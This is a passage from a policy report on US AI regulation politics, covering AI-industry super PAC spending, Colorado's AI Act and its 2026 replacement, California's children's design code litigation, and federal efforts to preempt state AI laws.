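As Lapowsky points out, copying has a different effect here than it does in privacy. A state that copies another state's privacy law gives its residents new rights, whereas a state that copies SB 53 gives the largest developers duties they already have in California. The main addition is another attorney general who can punish violations. Copying SB 53 is still worth something, because the second law would remain if California weakened or repealed its own.

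### Two campaign networks

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Conway is another backer.

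Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Its affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to preempt them, Common Dreams reported. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Both groups raise very large funds, spend against candidates who favor rules they dislike, and support friendly candidates in both parties.

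Public First was founded a few months later to counter it, and favors stronger safeguards. Reporters usually describe Public First as backed by Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company itself has given millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

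Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future is the largest campaign against AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that it was a response to Anthropic's support for state laws.

### The primary in Manhattan

In October 2025, Bores announced a run for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first major target. Its first advertisement, in December, said his bill would "crush innovation". By February 2026 the group had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

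The two networks eventually spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, by Sledge's count of federal filings. Leading the Future spent about $8 million of that against him, which leaves roughly $13 million from Public First. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the groups that favored AI safety rules, including You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, who also holds a stake in Anthropic. By any of these counts, Bores's supporters in the AI dispute spent at least 50% more than his opponents.

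He lost the June 23 primary anyway, finishing second to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The side with more AI money lost, and it is hard to credit the other side's AI money for the result. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind Lasher, and outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, according to Yildirim (2026), in *AI Super PAC's First Major Target Loses New York Congressional Primary*.

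Lasher's win was also a poor result for anyone who wanted less regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take "cues from either of you".

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode sponsored SB 53, so Calvin has an interest in saying this. The attacks made Bores nationally known, but millions of dollars of advertising supporting him would also have raised his standing, and the two effects are impossible to separate.

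### State races and the November results

More than $20 million of AI money had gone into state races by August 2026, most of it from Meta and Google, according to Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, and it joined Google in backing another that focused on California's legislature (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Meta had put $65 million into two of its groups by early 2026.

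This spending bears more directly on state law than the Bores race does, because the winners will vote on state bills. It is also harder to connect to any one subject. Meta has fought state bills on privacy and children's use of social media, and a legislator it helps elect could be useful on all of them.

In the federal elections, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Their largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was the $4.8 million that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported in close races also lost.

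Those defeats are weak evidence about the politics of AI, since Democrats won control of Congress the same night and Republicans in close races would have struggled with or without the money. The networks' victories are even weaker evidence, because by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future's money in the general election went mostly to safe seats. A super PAC that supports candidates who are going to win anyway can report an excellent record without changing any result.

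Voters had not ranked AI high among their concerns either. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI came 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than that of any other. But voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether the money changed any state bill

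Altman's verdict is right only if the purpose of the spending was to win elections. Kovacevich thinks much of it was "about sending a signal to other politicians". On this view, Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that anyone who regulated AI without the industry's agreement would be attacked, and Public First wanted to show them that such a person would have help. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores had warned the attacks would deter other state lawmakers.

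Hochul's rewrite is the best candidate for a change caused by the money. Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores in the same week that Hochul sent her proposal, more than six months before the primary. One person who had seen the proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." But that is an anonymous guess, and a governor's staff would hardly have replaced a whole bill in response to an advertisement that had just appeared. The threat to Bores had been public since November, so it may have mattered earlier. Gounardes said that he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. This is evidence of pressure, but weaker evidence that Hochul gave in to it.

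There is even less evidence that legislators were frightened off. The pressure on Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill came from the White House. He campaigned against AI super PACs, won his race for the state Senate in June and said he would keep working on AI. Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement almost unanimously at the height of the fight over Bores. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, and Republicans were among the sponsors.

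Legislators retreated from some of their broader proposals, such as holding developers responsible for biased systems. An Associated Press report published by ABC News attributes the retreat to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier bills, not to campaign spending.

The spending may still have deterred legislators in ways that are hard to detect. A legislator who decides not to introduce a bill, or who leaves out a release ban to avoid a fight, leaves no record of it. Counting bills would not reveal the effect either, because legislators can introduce more bills and put less in each. The 2027 sessions will be a better test, since they are the first in which every sponsor will have seen what the networks spent in Bores's race. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

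## Two laws replaced after lawsuits: Colorado's AI Act and California's children's design code

In Colorado and California, companies kept fighting a new law after the governor had signed it. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. Two years later, before any company had to comply with it, the state replaced it with a narrower one. California passed a law on the design of online services for children in 2022, lost repeatedly in court, and replaced it in September 2026 with one that lawyers call stricter.

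### The 2024 Act and the governor's doubts

Colorado's AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about someone's employment, loans, housing, insurance, education, healthcare, legal services or essential government services. The Act divided duties between the developer, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a developer, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

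Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. A system could discriminate in this sense without anyone intending it to. The more specific duties were:

- Developers had to tell deployers what kind of data they had used for training, how they had tested for bias and what the system's known limits were.
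- Deployers had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact at least once a year.
- Developers and deployers had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of finding that a system had discriminated.
- Deployers had to tell people before using AI in a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal.

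Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, modeled Colorado's AI bill on one in Connecticut. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the text could be traced to a model bill from an HR technology company. Workday, which sells HR software, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It congratulated Governor Jared Polis on the new law and hoped other states would follow. Other technology companies had wanted him to veto it. The Colorado Technology Association, which has more than 300 members, called the process "rushed" and warned that people would appeal any decision they disliked.

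Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He worried about its effect on the state's technology companies and about a patchwork of state rules. He was willing to sign because the Act would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it.

A week later 16 organizations, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the State Privacy and Security Coalition, wrote that they shared his concerns. In their letter, the American Financial Services Association's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), they complained that the bill had gone through the legislature in less than four weeks. They acknowledged that the sponsors had tried to pass the same text in Colorado and Connecticut to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but said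 they had often had to read Connecticut's amendments to find out what Colorado's would be. They also argued that Colorado was now at a unique disadvantage because Connecticut's bill had died after a veto threat.

On June 13 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez promised in an open letter to revise the Act (State of Colorado, 2024). They would narrow the definition of AI, concentrate on developers instead of small companies that use their software, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. The right of appeal would become a right to complain to the attorney general. They were also open to a delay, and said they were responding to the concerns of "home grown businesses". Few cases offer better evidence of influence, since Rodriguez, the Act's sponsor, agreed to reopen it less than four weeks after Polis signed it.

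### Two failed rewrites and a delay

Rodriguez introduced SB 318, his bill to amend the Act, in late April 2025. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. A week later, with technology companies, consumer groups and legislators still unable to agree, he asked a Senate committee to kill the bill, which it did, 5 to 2. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, had proposed delaying the Act until January 2027, but Democrats voted that down, The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reported.

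An attempt in the House to postpone the Act also failed. The bill died at midnight while Representative Brianna Titone, one of the Act's original sponsors, was still discussing amendments. She complained that AI companies had begun calling legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez abandoned SB 318.

Polis then put the Act on the agenda of a special session in August 2025, which he had called mainly to deal with a budget shortfall. Legislators introduced four competing bills, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. On the first day, a committee rejected Baisley's bill to repeal the Act by 3 votes to 2.

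By that Sunday night, Rodriguez believed he had a deal. The Alamosa Citizen reported that the deal would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said the deal "fell short".

Liability was hard to assign because employers usually can't inspect the software they buy, and the companies that sell it can't control how employers use it. The deal collapsed on Monday, and Rodriguez reduced his bill to a delay of the AI Act until June 30, 2026. Titone withdrew her name from the bill and told colleagues that big technology companies "do not want any liability", according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The House passed the delay 48 to 14, and Polis signed it on August 28.

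The Act was still law in August, so Business Law Today called the outcome "no victory for Big Tech." But the delay gave opponents another legislative session and time to sue.

### xAI and the Justice Department

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on April 9, 2026. Its main claims were that the Act compelled speech and favored some viewpoints, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the constitutional right to equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI also argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and instructions to fit the state's views.

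The Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws, asked to join the suit on April 24. It had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its press release, the department objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, yet exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

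The Act did contain such an exemption, for AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, though widening a pool is different from preferring some of the people in it. The Act also applied only to "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so Colorado could have argued that it merely required companies to look for discrimination that other laws already banned.

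The legislature acted before any court decided these questions. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the case continued, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote.

Legislators had been trying to rewrite the Act since 2024, and they would have faced the June 30 deadline even if nobody had sued. The lawsuit probably did more to weaken consumer groups' bargaining position than to prompt the rewrite. Before the court blocked enforcement, these groups could refuse a weak deal knowing that the original Act would take effect if talks failed. Afterward, refusing might have left them with no enforceable law.

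### A rejected job applicant under both laws

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned that xAI's pending suit could delay it.

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees uses a vendor's software to score job applications. The software relies on a record that wrongly shows a woman was fired from her last job. It gives her a low score, and the company rejects her.

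| Issue | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the software for bias | Company must assess it at least once a year | No such duty |
| Notice before the decision | Company tells her directly, with a plain description of the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of the rejection | Main reasons, how the software contributed, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; she can ask for the software's name and the types and sources of data |
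| Correcting the false record | Yes | Yes, but she cannot demand a change to the score itself |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Company discovers discrimination | Must tell the attorney general | No such duty |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that find and fix it themselves and follow a recognized risk framework | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, until 2030; not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations |

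She can get the false record corrected under either law. Under the 2026 law, the company must tell her that software influenced the decision but does not have to give its main reasons. The 2026 law is more exact about the review, requiring a trained reviewer who looks at the underlying evidence and has the authority to overturn the decision. However, a company that rejects thousands of applicants could argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable. The attorney general must issue rules on these rights by January 1, which gives companies and consumer groups another chance to argue over what "commercially reasonable" means.

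The two laws differ more when the software is biased than when it uses wrong information. If it scores women lower than equally qualified men, a rejected woman cannot see the pattern from her own case. The 2024 Act would have required her prospective employer to look for it every year. The 2026 law leaves her to sue under existing discrimination law, which requires evidence she probably doesn't have. The two texts support the privacy group EPIC's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

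Software companies still share liability under the 2026 law, which came nine months after they rejected a deal on the issue in August 2025. Both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws, with fault divided according to each one's share. A developer is responsible only if the employer used the software as intended, but the developer generally cannot use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the employer. For that reason, Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

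Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and the legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

### Who negotiated the replacement

*Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, describes the new text as the result of several years of talks between groups that wanted more regulation and groups worried about its cost. Berrick Abramson of Confluence Strategies facilitated an AI policy working group that took part.

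The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), which records the Senate committee hearing on May 5, lists no witness who opposed the bill outright. The Colorado Technology Association supported it, as did the ACLU of Colorado, a disability rights coalition and the state's largest teachers' union. Witnesses from both sides wanted amendments, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network as well as Consumer Reports and a local of the communications workers' union. The committee approved the bill unanimously, and the House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9, PPC Land (2026) reported.

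Some supporters had obtained exemptions. The Colorado Hospital Association had signed the industry letter of May 2024, and the 2026 law exempts hospitals from most of its duties, except when they make hiring decisions. It has only light notice rules for patients. Insurers already subject to the state's rules on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business. The 2024 Act had treated insurers in much the same way, so this was not a new concession.

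Rodriguez sponsored the replacement but said, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that." He told colleagues that the 2024 Act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending, according to Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor*. His account leaves out that he had signed the June 2024 letter conceding that the definition of AI might be too broad, and that he had drafted a bill in 2025 that dropped the duty of reasonable care.

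The 2026 law did not give companies everything that Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had offered in their letter. The letter proposed ending advance disclosure, replacing the appeal with a complaint to the attorney general, and focusing on developers. The law keeps advance notice and human review, and employers and lenders still have most of the duties. Two years of lobbying removed the duties to prevent discrimination but left in place most of the rights of people who are turned down.

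### California's design code

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 followed a similar British code and passed unanimously. It applied to businesses whose online services children under 18 were likely to use, including services not aimed at children. Before offering a new service, a business had to assess in writing how the service might harm children, including through harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risks. It also had to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The Act required high privacy settings by default and restricted how businesses could use children's data. The attorney general could seek up to $7,500 per affected child.

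NetChoice sued in December 2022, arguing that the Act violated the First Amendment. *NetChoice v. Bonta* then produced three rulings:

1. In September 2023 a federal district judge blocked the whole Act, which kept it from taking effect as planned in July 2024.
2. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed about the assessments. It lifted the rest of the injunction and told the judge to examine the other provisions more carefully.
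3. In March 2025 the judge blocked the whole Act again, partly because deciding which services children are likely to use depends on the services' content. California appealed.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling was the most useful to legislators because it separated one provision from the others. The judges objected that this provision made companies give an opinion about which content might harm children and then act on it, in effect as censors for the state. They did not rule out all regulation of how companies use children's data.

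Governor Newsom signed AB 226 on September 10, 2026. It repeals the code and replaces it with similar but stricter requirements for protecting children's data, according to WilmerHale. AB 1709, which he signed the same day, bans addictive features on certain platforms for users under 16.

A children's law can become both stricter and easier to defend in court. A ban on selling a child's location is stricter than a duty to assess the risks of selling it, and it is easier to defend because it does not require the company to express an opinion. AB 226 will be vulnerable if it still requires companies to judge content, or if its coverage depends on what a service publishes. NetChoice has fought the old code since 2022 and has good reason to challenge the new one on both points.

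### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have generally been able to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. If a state requires businesses to express an opinion on a disputed subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny. Few laws pass this test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

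The duties in AI laws vary widely. Some require companies to disclose only plain facts, such as the name of the software or that it influenced a hiring decision. Duties to provide human review, correct data and keep records mostly regulate conduct. Colorado's 2026 law consists largely of duties like these, so it should be much easier to defend in court than the 2024 Act.

It is less clear whether courts would uphold impact assessments. NetChoice's victory suggests that they may not, but the Ninth Circuit objected to California's assessments because they dealt with children's exposure to disfavored speech, and it suggested that a state might lawfully require companies to measure and report other kinds of risk. Whether a hiring tool rejects more women than equally qualified men is a statistical question about a product, so Colorado could have made a reasonable case for its assessments. Ninth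 Circuit rulings also don't bind federal courts in Colorado.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fall somewhere in between. A company that publishes its safety framework is stating facts about its own practices. Its judgment about whether its model might help someone build a weapon is closer to an opinion, but not an opinion about whose speech is harmful. Limits on what a chatbot may tell its users are the duties most at risk, because they restrict speech directly.

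xAI's argument would go much further. If training a model is protected expression, then any rule about how to train one restricts speech, including a duty to take reasonable care. This is more plausible for a general chatbot such as xAI's Grok, whose answers reflect choices about tone and politics, than for a program that gives job applicants a number. The 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care applied to a general chatbot only when someone used it in a consequential decision. Otherwise, the company mainly had to make sure that users knew they were dealing with AI.

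### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not legislated. Companies have argued that this prevents one state from regulating products made elsewhere. The argument suits AI developers, who usually train one model for the whole country and cannot easily make a separate one for Colorado.

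*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened that argument considerably. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Producers said the law would force them to change how they raised pigs nationwide. The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold the dismissal of their suit. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has large practical effects elsewhere. The main rule is that a state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders.

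Companies can still argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. A majority of the justices kept that test, and four thought the pork producers' complaint was strong enough to proceed. The argument most threatens duties governing how a developer trains or releases a model, such as those in SB 1047 or the 2024 Act's duty of care for developers. It is weak against Colorado's rule that a local employer must tell a rejected applicant what role software played in the decision, because both the decision and the applicant are in the state.

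State AI laws also rarely favor local firms. SB 53 imposes the same duties on developers in San Francisco and Seattle, and many of the companies it covers are Californian. The cost of following several states' rules is a serious complaint, but after *Ross* it is mainly for Congress to address. The Federal Trade Commission made a separate argument, federal preemption, against laws like Colorado's in July 2026.

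### Rewriting a law before or after a ruling

Colorado's legislators rewrote their Act without knowing which parts a court would have struck down. They removed the duty of reasonable care, the bias assessments and the diversity exemption, which were central to the lawsuits, though some of these might have survived. California's legislators had three rulings to guide them when they wrote AB 226, but the litigation meant years of delay for protections they had expected to start in 2024.

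The replacement law was better for companies in Colorado, where they had won only a temporary order, than in California, where NetChoice had twice persuaded a judge to block the whole code. An injunction stops a law but does not prevent the legislature from writing another one. Children's safety also has broader support than rules on hiring software. Colorado's governor, Polis, had also asked for changes to the Act on the day he signed it, while California's governor, Newsom, signed both the original design code and its stricter replacement.

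## Attempts to override state law from Washington

An act of Congress could displace similar laws in every state at once, whereas a lawsuit can block one state's law. Companies have asked Congress for such acts on privacy, self-driving vehicles and AI, but had not obtained one by early December 2026. They had lost ground on AI. In 2025 their allies in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the three main House and Senate bills on advanced AI in late 2026 would all let stricter state laws stand.

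### The patchwork argument

The case for overriding state laws has four steps:

1. State laws differ in their definitions, duties and deadlines.
2. A company that serves the whole country has to follow all of them.
3. Following many laws costs far more than following one, and the cost slows the spread of useful technology.
4. Congress could replace them with a single law that protects people well enough.

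State laws differ, but most state privacy laws share one framework, and state laws on the most advanced AI models are even more alike. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially identical".

A company can also follow the strictest law everywhere. California usually gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. This works less well when state requirements differ in kind, such as separate filings with separate agencies. It also lets the strictest state set rules for people who never voted for its legislators, which is a fair complaint even when compliance is cheap.

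The best-known estimate of the cost of state privacy laws comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help to fund. In 2022, ITIF estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual cost. ITIF assumed that every state would pass a law if Congress did not, and nearly five years later fewer than half have done so.

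A national law would also save less than ITIF's total, because it would have costs of its own. In 2019 ITIF estimated these at about $122 billion a year for a strict federal law and $6 billion for a light one. The two studies don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that making the law lenient would save companies more than making it uniform.

The largest estimate for AI is from the trade association CCIA, which calculated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or roughly 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That revenue depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.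 The estimate is a forecast of economic growth and is of little use for measuring what companies spend on lawyers.

CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only those 131 can impose compliance costs, although businesses also pay people to monitor the rest. The cost to small firms is a better argument against a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered ordinary employers, than against California's SB 53, which mainly affects very large developers.

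Congress could write a good national law, but supporting a bill that overrides state laws without replacing them amounts to arguing for no rules. A bill's prospects have depended heavily on how much federal protection it offered, though even a fairly strong privacy bill failed.

### Federal privacy bills

Companies and most Republicans wanted a federal privacy law to override state laws, while most Democrats wanted it to let people sue. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a compromise bill, would have overridden most state privacy laws, with exceptions such as Illinois's law on biometric data, and allowed limited private lawsuits after a two-year delay. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 to 2 in July 2022.

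The bill never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi said it did not guarantee Californians the protections their own law gave them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered its enforcement too weak.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which again would have both preempted state laws and allowed private lawsuits. California's privacy agency opposed the preemption, and business groups opposed the lawsuits. Civil rights groups turned against the bill after a revised draft dropped its rules on discrimination. House Republican leaders also disliked it, and in June the committee canceled its vote minutes before the meeting.

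Delay has made this bargain harder to strike. In mid-2022 only five states had comprehensive privacy laws, so a federal law overriding them would have given most Americans rights they lacked. By late 2026, 23 states had such laws and some of those laws had become much stricter, so more members of Congress have a home-state law to defend.

The SECURE Data Act of 2026, a House bill, would limit data collection in much the same way as Virginia's law. If Congress enacted such a limit and barred states from going further, Maryland could no longer enforce its stricter one, but it could if the federal limit were only a minimum. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will have to be reintroduced if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027.

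### Who regulates a car that drives itself

Federal law already overrides some state laws on vehicles. Under a 1966 statute, once the federal government sets a safety standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance, states may not enforce a different standard for that aspect. States license drivers, register vehicles, set insurance requirements and write traffic laws.

This division made sense while the driver was a person. A self-driving system is part of the vehicle, which the federal government regulates, but it also does the job of the driver, whom states regulate. Because the federal government has written few standards for these systems, states have had room to regulate them.

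In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles, even where no federal standard existed. It would also have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that did not meet federal standards, compared with 2,500 under the law at the time. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, the next month. Several Democratic senators held it up because they worried about safety and because it did not stop companies from requiring passengers to give up their right to sue. Both bills died when that Congress ended.

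State officials worried most about the word "performance". A rule that vehicles must stop for school buses is a traffic law, but it also describes how a self-driving system must perform. Representative Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who sponsored the 2017 House bill, proposed a new SELF DRIVE Act in 2026, and the same objection applies to any broad ban on state performance rules. For example, companies and California could disagree over whether the state's requirement of a million test miles for trucks is a vehicle standard or a driving test.

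The companies' case for one national rule is stronger for self-driving vehicles than for AI. Trucks cross state lines, and a federal agency with decades of experience can already set vehicle standards and order recalls. But that agency would have to write standards for driving systems before a national rule that states cannot exceed could replace California's regulation.

### The ten-year moratorium and the defense bill

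The first attempt to override state AI laws would not have replaced them with federal rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate, and start-up lobbyists supported a pause.

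Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. In June, 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to remove it. Its supporters offered to cut the period to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but they could not keep their own side united. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Not all 99 senators had opposed it from the start, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost.

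That autumn the moratorium's supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A coalition of technology companies pushed for this with the backing of the White House's AI chief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). President Trump also endorsed the plan. On December 2, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision.

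Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes the coalition opposing preemption as child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders. They would struggle to agree on an AI law, but they only had to agree that Congress should not wipe out state laws without replacing them. Child-safety groups had a particular reason to join because states had written most of the laws they wanted to keep.

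Transformer is sympathetic to regulation, but its conclusion that preemption without a real federal substitute was "dead in the water" has held up so far. Industry had started to offer more in return for preemption before the defense bill failed. Transformer noted that Nathan Leamer, who runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, had by then begun to endorse a fuller federal framework.

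### What the president and his agencies could do alone

On December 11, nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband program's funding that is not needed to build networks.

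A president can use an executive order to have government lawyers sue a state, direct federal agencies to use powers they already have, and set conditions on grants if Congress has allowed that. An executive order cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. That takes an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to make it, or a court ruling. SB 53 therefore still took effect in California three weeks after Trump signed the order.

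The threat to broadband money may be the most effective part, because a legislature may drop a bill to avoid losing funds without a judge ever ruling on whether the threat was lawful. The threat is also legally doubtful, because courts expect Congress to state the conditions on a grant clearly, and that July the Senate had voted down a moratorium tied to the same broadband program. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wrote that the president had no authority "to ban state AI regulation", which is correct, at least as far as the order itself goes.

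The White House also lobbied Republican states directly. In Utah, it opposed Representative Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans. The bill did not become law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted a state AI law and said that an executive order could not preempt state legislation. The state Senate passed an AI bill, but the House, whose speaker preferred to leave the subject to the federal government, did not pass it in the regular session. Both legislatures have large Republican majorities, so a Republican president should have the most influence in states like these. Utah is the clearer case because the White House opposed a specific bill there.

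Democratic states mostly continued to legislate. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had objected to state-by-state AI rules in 2025. In May 2026 CCIA asked him to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of state rules. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it and said it underlined the urgency of American leadership in AI. EPIC called it "light on protection". Like the order, the framework did not displace any state law, because it only recommended what Congress should pass.

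The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then tried a different approach, voting 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a federal law overrides a state law even though Congress did not explicitly provide for it, usually because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Under the argument outlined in the December order, a state that makes a company alter an AI model's truthful answers might be forcing it into deceptive business practices, which federal law bans.

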